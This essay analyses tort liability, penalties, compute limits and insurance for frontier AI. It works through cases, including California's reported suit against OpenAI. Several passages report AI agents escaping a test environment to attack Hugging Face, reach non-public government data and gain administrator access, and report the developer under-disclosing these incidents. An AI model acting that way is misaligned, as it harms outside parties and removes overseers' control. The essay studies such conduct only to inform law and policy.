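One form of strict liability applies to defective products. In 1963, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, the California Supreme Court held a manufacturer liable to a man injured by a home power tool, whether or not it had been careless. But if the claimant argues that a product's design is defective, the court often has to compare the design's risks with its benefits, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. California makes that comparison easier for claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

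Claimants are now applying these theories to chatbots. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads both strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a person who says that ChatGPT fed the delusions and violent planning of its user, her stalker. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) called such theories untested. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against Character.AI, another chatbot company, but that early ruling doesn't bind other courts. A US Senate bill would settle the matter by classifying AI systems as products and letting both officials and individuals sue, according to Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments*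 (2025).

Product liability applies poorly to harm during training because the developer hasn't yet sold anyone a product. At least one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was experimental.

The other main form of strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. These are uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training a frontier model might qualify if nobody knows how to make it safe, but no appellate court appears to have decided whether it does. A claimant would also have to show physical harm, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face accessed data but injured nobody.

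### Why a broken rule isn't enough in federal court

A legislature could try to avoid these difficulties by letting any citizen sue a developer that exceeded a training limit. Such a law would mostly fail in US federal courts, because the Constitution requires private plaintiffs to have a concrete injury even when Congress has given them a right to sue.

The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the Supreme Court decided 5–4 in 2021. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had compared customers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and put alerts on the files of people whose names happened to match. Sergio Ramirez discovered this when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people in the same position.

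The Court assumed that TransUnion had broken a federal law requiring reasonable procedures for accuracy. But it allowed damages on that claim only for the 1,853 people whose files had gone to outside businesses. The other 6,332 had false and insulting alerts in files that no lender had seen. The majority compared this to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer. A serious and imminent risk of harm can justify an injunction, but the risk alone doesn't entitle anyone to damages.

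If Congress banned training runs above 10^25 FLOP, a neighbour of the data centre would probably be in the same position as those 6,332 people. The developer would have broken the law, but the neighbour could show only a possibility of future harm. Public authorities don't face this obstacle when they enforce their own laws, so a federal conduct-based rule needs a public enforcer. State courts can set their own requirements, and Justice Thomas pointed out in his dissent that claims like Ramirez's might move there.

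### What changes for software in the European Union

The European Union is making damages claims easier to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes on a disk or through the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

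As under the old law, the claimant needs to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release, and manufacturers can be liable for defects that a later update introduces.

The larger change concerns evidence. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A breach of the AI Act might sometimes qualify, so a claimant could use the breach against a developer that escaped a fine. When technical complexity makes proof excessively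 difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Even so, the directive wouldn't have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used purely for work, and the loss of non-professional data. It also applies only once a product is on the market or in service. Manufacturers can generally argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when they released the product, which may be a strong defense for an ability that emerges unexpectedly from training.

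### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation in a state court in San Francisco. He called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he said, OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI also removes or omits some safeguards while it trains and tests models. Developers can have a good reason to do this, since they can't measure how dangerous a model is if it refuses to attack anything. But the more accurately a test measures a dangerous ability, the more important it is to contain the model securely.

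The attack was the best known of many incidents. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state alleges that in one case OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites. In another, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

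Neither of the state's two claims is under SB 53. The caption cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of its civil code on public nuisance. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not covered the incident, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thought this was a mistake. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but, after the attack, asked the state to strengthen it.

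Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which sounds like a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. He could try to bring SB 53 into the case through the unfair-competition statute, which lets the state sue over a business practice that breaks another law. But an internal policy isn't necessarily part of the published framework, and OpenAI's framework is mainly about released models.

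#### Does the state have to show injury?

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. To prove deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public. It doesn't need to find anyone who believed them or lost money, and in that respect the claim works like a conduct-based rule.

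Public nuisance is less clear-cut. The state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by a community or a considerable number of people, but a continuing hazard can be enough, even without an injured claimant or a calculation of damages. In 2017, in *People v. ConAgra*, a California appeals court upheld much of an order that made former lead-paint manufacturers pay to find and remove lead paint in homes. The money was meant to prevent further poisoning, not to compensate people for past injuries. California similarly argues that unsafe testing puts internet users at risk, and that this potential harm outweighs the testing's social value.

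OpenAI could reply that the attack wronged one company, which can bring its own claim, and that OpenAI has since repaired the test environment. Courts also disagree about how broadly nuisance law should apply. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against the drug company Johnson & Johnson, refusing to extend public nuisance to the marketing of opioids. The state's unfair-competition claim looks safer, at least on the misleading statements.

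#### Remedies and OpenAI's answer

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the return of any money obtained unlawfully, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half of what SB 53 allows for a single violation.

The total could still be much larger, depending on what counts as a violation. When California sued Johnson & Johnson under the same law for misleading people about surgical mesh, the courts counted individual marketing communications as violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, at only $1,250 per violation.

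Court orders would probably affect OpenAI more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would require the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge could enforce such an order before anyone else was harmed, and OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it disobeyed.

The lawsuit should also help the state get evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the accusation that the company withheld details of "the full universe of incidents". If that is true, the state knows only the outline of many incidents and will need the court's powers to learn the rest.

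OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address it, including by publishing technical reports and strengthening safeguards. Pointing to other companies with the same problem is a fair objection to the state's choice of defendant, but a weak defense against the claims. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

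California's suit therefore combines harm-based liability with pre-harm enforcement. A real attack prompted the suit and supplies most of the evidence. But the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public, and it wants to prevent another incident rather than win compensation for Hugging Face. If the agents had stayed inside the test environment, Bonta could have brought the same unfair-competition claim over misleading statements, though he might never have learned that they were misleading.

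### Two suits that need more injury

Four advocacy groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same unfair-competition statute four days earlier. They want a court to halt further development of frontier models, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on both past incidents and the companies' own forecasts of catastrophe.

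Unlike Bonta, the groups must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, a requirement that California's voters added for private plaintiffs in 2004. Staff time may count. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, the state's supreme court accepted in 2023 that an association had lost property when it diverted employees to deal with an insurer's policy. But the groups would have to link their own spending to particular unlawful practices, and a judge may hesitate to stop five companies' research on that basis.

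Florida's suit against OpenAI is closer to an ordinary damages case. The *Complaint* (2026), which the Florida Attorney General's Office filed on June 1, alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and addicted children. The state is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* counts ten claims, including two for negligence, two for product liability and four for deceptive or unfair practices. The state wants damages, an injunction and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

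| Claim | Injury required | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, by a victim | The claimant's own loss | Damages |
| Unfair competition, by California | None | Court orders and penalties |
| Public nuisance, by California | Interference with a public right, which may include a continuing hazard | Removal of the hazard |
| Unfair competition, by advocacy groups | The groups' lost money or property | Court orders |
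| Negligence and product liability, by Florida | Actual harm to Floridians | Damages |

Florida must connect conversations with ChatGPT, a released product, to particular deaths and injuries, which will probably require a long argument about what each person would have done without it. But the harm Florida alleges is of a kind that courts routinely compensate. California's case for causation is easier to make, but it involves much less damage.

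### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Liability can make a company careful only to the extent that it can pay. Florida's complaint puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion. US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at over $10 million. At $10 million each, damages for 85,000 deaths would equal $850 billion. A pandemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. Even if the company's shares kept their value, which they wouldn't, it could pay only about 8.5 percent of that.

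Shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested. If a disaster would already bankrupt a developer, the threat of damages gives its owners no extra reason to prevent a larger one. Much smaller damages would bankrupt a smaller developer, and a developer that expects to fail commercially anyway may hardly consider the threat.

Making executives personally liable, as Florida is trying to do with Altman, would put at risk fortunes they might otherwise keep after the company collapsed. This would add little money for victims, but executives may be more careful if they could lose their own assets as well as their jobs. But courts usually require proof that the executive took part in the wrongdoing, so a chief executive might reduce their legal risk by knowing less about the company's tests.

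### When nobody can trace the harm

Many victims will never know which model was used to harm them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of what users asked for, but someone who downloads a model's parameters can run it in private and delete the evidence. Criminals can also combine several models. The undisclosed incidents at OpenAI show that even when a developer has records, victims may depend on it to tell them, although Pusateri said in October that OpenAI had notified the organisations affected.

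Courts have dealt before with products that couldn't be traced to their makers. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer or other illnesses because their mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, but they couldn't tell which of some 200 manufacturers had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them recover damages from the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each paying in proportion to its market share.

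That solution depended on the pills being practically identical. AI models differ in what they can do and how well they resist misuse, so dividing damages by market share would make the most popular developer pay the most for a weapon that its model might have refused to help with. Charging each developer for the risk it added would be fairer. A company whose model raised an attacker's chances of success from 10 to 15 percent would pay a third of the damages, even though the attack would probably have succeeded without the model. But a court would need reliable estimates of both percentages, and capability tests can't yet provide them.

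A law could instead require developers to keep records and mark their models' output. Records would most help honest companies and the people they harm, because a thief who copied a model would turn off the record-keeping.

### Punitive damages for a disaster that hasn't happened

Some catastrophes would leave no court to hear the case. In his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making developers pay for the risk of such a disaster when something smaller goes wrong.

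Weil observes that negligence law focuses on particular precautions and is poorly suited to deciding whether a company should have built a system at all. He would treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make the developer strictly liable. He would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when the incident shows that the developer risked a catastrophe too large to insure.

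A simplified version of the calculation goes as follows. Let p be the probability of the uninsurable catastrophe when the developer went ahead, H the harm it would do, and n the number of smaller, compensable incidents one would expect from the same risky conduct. The punitive damages in each case are

D = p × H / n

The developer can expect to pay the punitive damages, D, about n times, once for each smaller incident, for a total of p × H, the catastrophe's probability times its cost. For example, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $1 billion. If two smaller incidents are expected, each would carry $500 million in punitive damages. A large AI company can pay that but could never pay $10 trillion.

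Weil's proposal gives the developer a reason to reduce the catastrophic risk before it trains the model. Weil would also give the largest awards when the precautions that prevent the small accident would do most to prevent the large one, so that the developer can't escape liability just by fixing minor faults.

Estimating p is the weakest part of the scheme. If one expert puts it at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 100, the award in this example ranges from $5 million to $50 billion. A jury would have to decide one of the most disputed questions in AI safety to set the award. Weil's supporters can reply that a regulator has to make the same guess when it decides whether to allow a model, but a regulator can revise its guess and doesn't have to collect damages based on it.

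American law would also need to change. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, which the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence, while Weil would award them without any such finding. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If Hugging Face had lost $5 million, an award of $500 million would be a hundred times its loss. *TXO v. Alliance Resources* gives Weil some support, because in 1993 the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, partly in view of the harm that the defendant's scheme might have done. But in 2007, in *Philip Morris v. Williams*, the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuries to people outside the case, who would include most of the people killed in a catastrophe.

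The proposal also depends on smaller incidents occurring first as a warning. If a model behaved well until it was too powerful to stop, there would be no smaller case in which to charge its developer for the risk. When small incidents do occur, a company that owes $500 million for each one has a strong motive to conceal them. OpenAI reported 80 incidents to California but had published 27, which suggests that concealment is a realistic worry even without such a penalty.

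### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. Victims could then collect more than the developer could pay. An insurer that might lose billions would want to inspect the developer's safeguards before a training run, and could charge a careless developer higher premiums. Liability could therefore influence developers' conduct before any harm occurs, and private inspectors would do part of a regulator's job.

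The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, for example, requires owners of American nuclear reactors to buy private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the owners contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. Cristian Trout argued for adapting this approach to AI in the 2024 paper *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*.

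Price-Anderson also limits the industry's liability to the money in the scheme and leaves Congress to find any more that is needed. Critics consider this a subsidy, because the owners don't pay for the worst accidents. An AI scheme would have a similar gap, probably a larger one. The advocacy groups' complaint cites a securities filing from November 2026 in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer whose policy pays at most $20 billion has no more reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $20 billion one.

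Insurers also need records of past losses to set a price. They have long records of fires and car crashes but none of AI catastrophes, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. An insurer without good data might also demand whatever is easy to audit, such as certificates and training courses, and miss the failures that matter.

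A duty to insure would be easy to enforce. It is a conduct-based rule, so the state could prove a breach by showing that a developer started a large training run without a valid policy. The legislature would still have to choose the amount of cover. If it is low, developers can buy it and carry on much as before. If no insurer will sell the amount required, the duty becomes a ban on the run until one agrees to.

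## When bans, fines and damages deter

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that should determine how much a state relies on damages and how much on safety rules: whether companies or the authority know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For frontier training, developers' greater knowledge of the risk favours liability. Running costs also favour liability, but by less than usual. Developers' limited assets and their chances of escaping a lawsuit favour safety rules.

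### Shavell's four factors

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had already put most of this into mathematics. A company can spend an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. Society is best off when x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. A company that faces only liability minimises a different sum:

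x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the probability that victims sue and y is the company's assets. The formula uses min(h, y), the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If victims always sue and the company can always pay, the two sums are equal, and the company takes the right amount of care without any official having to study its business. Otherwise, it generally takes too little care.

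Rules avoid that problem because a company has to meet the standard whether or not anyone could sue it. But the regulator in the model can't tell companies apart, so it sets a single standard suited to the average risk. Safe companies then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little.

In Shavell's example, companies would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident. Liability does better than the best single standard if each company has $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90 percent of the time, or if those figures are $70,000 and 65 percent. At $60,000 and 50 percent the standard does better, even though a company that would cause the average harm of $55,000 still expects to pay half of it.

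A frontier developer usually knows more than an official about its own model and safeguards, which is a good reason to let it choose its precautions. But this advantage is smaller than in ordinary accidents. In one of Shavell's examples, someone cuts down a tree and it falls on a neighbour's garage. No authority could know as much about that tree as the person cutting it down. An AI developer knows less in advance, because it often discovers what a model can do only after training it.

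Shavell also considered the case where an authority knows something about the risk that companies don't. Rules then do better when companies underestimate the danger. An authority might know more if it collected incident reports from every developer or had access to classified weapons research. But a compute limit makes little use of that knowledge, because it treats all training runs of the same size alike, as the single standard in Shavell's model does.

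Shavell noted that even a large firm can cause more harm than its assets could cover, as in a nuclear accident. Victims may also fail to sue because the harm is hard to trace, appears years later, or is spread so widely that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Crimes committed with an AI model's help will often be hard to trace.

Liability is cheaper to enforce than regulation because courts examine a company's precautions only after an accident. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, illustrates the saving with restaurants. A $2,000 sprinkler system cuts the long-term risk of a fire that does $100,000 of damage from 4 percent to 1 percent. Either the threat of damages or a fine is enough to make the owner install it. If each check costs $500, a regulator that inspects every restaurant spends the full $500 on each, while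 a court checks only the 1 percent that still have fires, which averages $5 per restaurant. Random inspections narrow the gap, but Shavell found that liability keeps its advantage.

*Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter published by the US National Academy of Engineering in 1994, extends this reasoning to very unlikely events, for which it considers lawsuits more effective than regulation. That conclusion may not apply to an AI catastrophe, even if one is very unlikely. The restaurant owner installs sprinklers because the threat of damages is credible, and Shavell assumed that the owner could pay. Without that assumption, lawsuits are still cheaper than regulation but may not deter anyone. Checking a frontier run might cost tens of millions of dollars, but that is small beside the possible loss, and few companies can afford such runs. The cost would matter much more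 under a limit low enough to cover thousands of small clusters.

### A run worth $5 billion

The following example is illustrative, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A developer expects a training run to earn it $5 billion more than it costs. The run has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The developer has $1 trillion in assets, and if the disaster happens, there is a 50 percent chance that a court will hold it liable. Its expected damages are

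0.001 × 0.5 × $1 trillion = $0.5 billion

The expected loss to society is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion, which is twice the $5 billion the run is worth to the developer. But the developer would pay on average only 5 percent of the harm, or $500 million, so it still expects to gain $4.5 billion and goes ahead. In Shavell's example the share was 50 percent, which was already too low.

Even if better courts made liability certain, expected damages would rise only to $1 billion, too little to stop the training run. If the developer instead had unlimited assets but kept its 50 percent chance of escaping liability, expected damages would be $5 billion, equal to its gain from the run.

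Suppose instead that the law forbids the run and the authority detects violations 90 percent of the time. A penalty F deters the developer if 0.9 × F is more than $5 billion, so F must exceed about $5.6 billion. That is a tiny fraction of the possible damage, and the developer can afford to pay it. The developer owes the penalty whenever the authority detects the run, even if nothing goes wrong, which is 99.9 percent likely.

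No fine described above comes close to $5.6 billion. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so California would have to prove more than 5,500 violations. The EU's limit of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would reach that sum only for a company with a turnover of about $185 billion. A penalty for breaking a ban would have to cancel the whole gain from training. The fines in these laws don't need to be that large, because they penalise missed duties, which a developer can usually perform for far less than the value of a training run.

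A legislature also couldn't just write $5.6 billion into a statute, because the run might be worth $20 billion, and the penalty would then have to exceed $22 billion. It makes more sense to tie the penalty to the developer's gains. The penalty should also rise with the amount of compute. If it is flat, a developer that has already decided to break a limit of 10^25 FLOP has no reason to stop before 10^27.

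American courts might object to a penalty of this size for a run that hurt nobody. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Supreme Court held that this would be an unconstitutionally excessive fine, partly because his failure to report had done little harm. The government could answer that a forbidden training run is much more dangerous than undeclared cash, and that $5.6 billion is less than the run's expected harm. But it would then have to defend its estimate of that harm, and a compute limit was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

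### Stopping the run and taking the chips

A smaller fine can deter a developer if an injunction also stops the training run, because the developer then loses the value of the run as well. Let V be that value and d the chance of detection. To deter, the fine must exceed V/d if the developer keeps the model, but only V × (1 − d)/d if the authority stops every run it detects.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed if the developer keeps the model | Fine needed if the authority stops the run |
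|---|---|---|
| 90% | $5.6 billion | $0.56 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 10% | $50 billion | $45 billion |
| 1% | $500 billion | $495 billion |

Money already spent on a stopped run counts toward the right-hand column. With a 90 percent chance of detection, a developer that expected to have spent more than $560 million before the authority stepped in would have no financial reason to start, even without a fine. With a 1 percent chance, the injunction makes almost no difference. The injunction also has to come before training finishes, because a court can't recover copies of a finished model that it doesn't know about.

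Losing chips would set a developer back for longer than having to delete a model, because the developer would still know how to train the model again but couldn't do so without chips. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, point out that computing power is excludable, meaning that a chip working for one user isn't available to another, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. With a 90 percent chance of detection, confiscating chips worth $2 billion would add $1.8 billion to the expected cost of the violation, not counting the later training runs those chips would have made possible. The authority could also confiscate chips from a start-up that has no cash to pay a fine. However, a judge might hesitate to allow this if the same chips served millions of customers.

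Personal penalties may deter an executive even when the company would be willing to pay a fine. The $5 billion goes to the company, and the executive who approves the run may receive only a small part of it. The Sanders and Casar bill would create a risk of prison, which could easily outweigh that share.

### When the harm is smaller

Liability deters better when the developer could pay for the harm. Suppose the same expected loss of $10 billion came from a 2 percent chance of $500 billion in damage. If the chance of a court holding the developer liable were still 50 percent, its expected damages would be $5 billion, ten times as much as before. Any increase in the chance of being held liable would then stop the run.

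If the worst possible outcome were $100 billion in damage and its probability stayed at 0.1 percent, the expected loss would be only $100 million. The run would then benefit society on balance, and a ban would forfeit $4.9 billion. Liability would allow the run and still encourage some care. The developer would expect to pay $50 million in damages, so it would buy a precaution that removed the risk for $30 million but refuse one that cost $70 million, even though society would gain from it. A rule requiring the $70 million precaution would do better than either a ban or liability alone.

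### The cost of blocking a safe run

A compute limit blocks harmless runs along with dangerous ones. Let s be the share of forbidden runs that are dangerous, and suppose that nobody can tell which they are in advance. Each blocked run costs society $5 billion, and each dangerous one would have caused an expected loss of $10 billion. The ban is worthwhile if

s × $10 billion > $5 billion

so more than half of the forbidden runs would have to be dangerous. This share changes a great deal with the assumptions.

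| Chance of disaster in a dangerous run | Share that must be dangerous if a run is worth $5 billion to society | Share that must be dangerous if a run is worth $20 billion to society |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Ban never worthwhile | Ban never worthwhile |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | Ban never worthwhile |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 20% |

The $20 billion column includes gains to customers, patients and other researchers, which together may exceed what the developer earns from a model. The probability of disaster matters even more. At $5 billion a run, someone who puts that probability at 1 in 100 should accept a ban even if nine out of ten blocked runs were harmless, but at 1 in 10,000 they should reject it even if every blocked run were dangerous. Much of the disagreement about banning large runs is probably over this number, which nobody can measure.

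A badly placed line makes a ban harder to justify, because a smaller share of the runs it forbids are dangerous.

Delaying a run costs less than banning it permanently. Suppose a year's delay costs a fifth of a run's $5 billion value, and tests during that year reveal which runs are dangerous. Delaying a harmless run then loses $1 billion, while stopping a dangerous one saves a net $5 billion. The delay is worthwhile if more than one run in six is dangerous, whereas a permanent ban is worthwhile only if more than one in two is.

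These calculations treat a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion. But people who insure their houses pay more than their expected loss to avoid ruin. A society might reasonably do the same to avoid a disaster from which it could never recover, and would then accept a ban at lower shares than those in the table.

### Certainty against severity

In theory, a state can make up for poor detection with larger fines, but fines, like damages, fail to deter when the developer can't pay enough. In the example, the necessary fine exceeds the developer's entire $1 trillion once the chance of detection falls below 0.5 percent. For a developer with $20 billion in assets, the threshold is 25 percent.

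Curl and Rozenshtein doubt that larger fines are a good substitute even when a company can pay them. They cite a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin for the claim that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, and suggest that governments may gain more from monitoring than from higher penalties. In the formula for the expected penalty, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection. Criminologists have mostly studied individual offenders, and a company with lawyers and accountants may behave more as the formula predicts. But its executives may also convince themselves that nobody will catch them, and a judge may be reluctant to impose an enormous fine even if the legislature has authorized it.

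Curl and Rozenshtein think a highly publicised case may do more by making punishment seem likely than through its effect on the defendant. California's suit against OpenAI could influence other developers in this way even if the penalties are small. The authority also needs the legal power, expertise and budget to bring more than one such case. If it lacks them, a training limit may be worse than no limit, because honest developers will comply and leave the largest training runs to those who ignore it.

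### When the developer is abroad

Courts can do little about a developer whose staff and assets are in another country. If a developer stands to gain $5 billion from a training run but keeps only $1 billion within a court's reach, it can lose no more than $1 billion in fines or damages. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore see more value in controlling chips and cloud computing in such cases, since that can block a run without a lawsuit against the developer.

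A domestic ban also achieves less if it causes someone abroad to train an equally dangerous model that nobody would otherwise have trained. If the probability of this is r, the ban prevents an expected loss of only (1 − r) × $10 billion. Since the ban costs $5 billion, it costs more than it saves when r exceeds 50 percent. But if a foreign company would have trained its own model anyway, the ban still removes the whole risk from the domestic run.

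### Using rules and liability together

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argued that a state should often use both safety rules and liability, which economists had generally treated as alternatives. Negligence law alone leads companies to take the wrong amount of care under uncertainty, such as when a developer does not know what precautions a court will later call reasonable. A safety standard can correct this, and it should be less strict than a standard used alone, because liability also gives companies a reason to take care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, called the result a conjecture and added a mild assumption to complete the argument.

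In Shavell's model, combining regulation and liability also works better than using either alone, unless liability is very weak. With regulation alone, the best standard in his example requires $86.12 of care. If companies have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90 percent of the time, adding liability lowers the best standard to $70, and most companies take more care than it requires because they fear damages. If companies have $60,000 and victims sue half the time, liability is too weak to make any company exceed the standard, so the best standard stays at $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

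The $5 billion run is an extreme version of that weak case. Adding liability to the ban lowers the necessary penalty only from $5.6 billion to $5 billion, because the developer already expects to pay $0.5 billion in damages. The possibility of lawsuits is therefore a poor reason to relax a limit on runs that could cause a catastrophe. But a developer that stays below the limit can still cause harm it can pay for, such as by letting its agents break into another company's systems. Liability gives it a reason to test those agents carefully, which the compute limit does not.

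Curl and Rozenshtein also expect that an effective system will need both prevention and a response to harm. Prevention matters most when harm is irreversible or happens too fast for anyone to respond. Waiting for harm lets lawmakers learn which risks are real, but victims bear the losses first and may lack the money to sue. D'Antoni and Tabbach, in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, add that combining the two can help when money can't fully compensate victims, as when someone dies. Their model assumes people can affect their own exposure to danger. Few people could do much to avoid a pandemic or a collapse of the power grid, so the model only loosely supports combining liability and regulation for such AI risks.

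A state that uses both regulation and liability has to decide whether obeying the rule protects a developer from lawsuits. Shavell (2012) argued that it shouldn't, because a regulator lacks the resources to examine as many aspects of a company's conduct as a court can. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, worry more about courts' mistakes, which make damages unpredictable and discourage innovation. They would sometimes let compliance with a safety standard rule out liability, and sometimes only reduce the penalties. Shavell's position suits a compute limit better, since training with less than 10^25 FLOP isn't evidence that a developer was careful. A developer whose safety case had passed a thorough outside review would have a better claim to reduced damages.

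A charge on each risky run is another way to combine the two systems. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, preferred to use liability as far as possible, because under liability the state doesn't have to estimate the expected harm in advance. He would add a tax only to make up for injurers who escape suit. The same reasoning could cover developers that can't pay. In the example, the developer expects to pay $0.5 billion of a $10 billion expected loss, so the charge would be $9.5 billion. It would stop the run worth $5 billion but allow one worth $12 billion, which a ban would forbid. But to set the charge, the state would have to settle on a probability of disaster. If the true figure were 1 in 10,000, the right charge would be only $0.95 billion, and the $5 billion run should go ahead.
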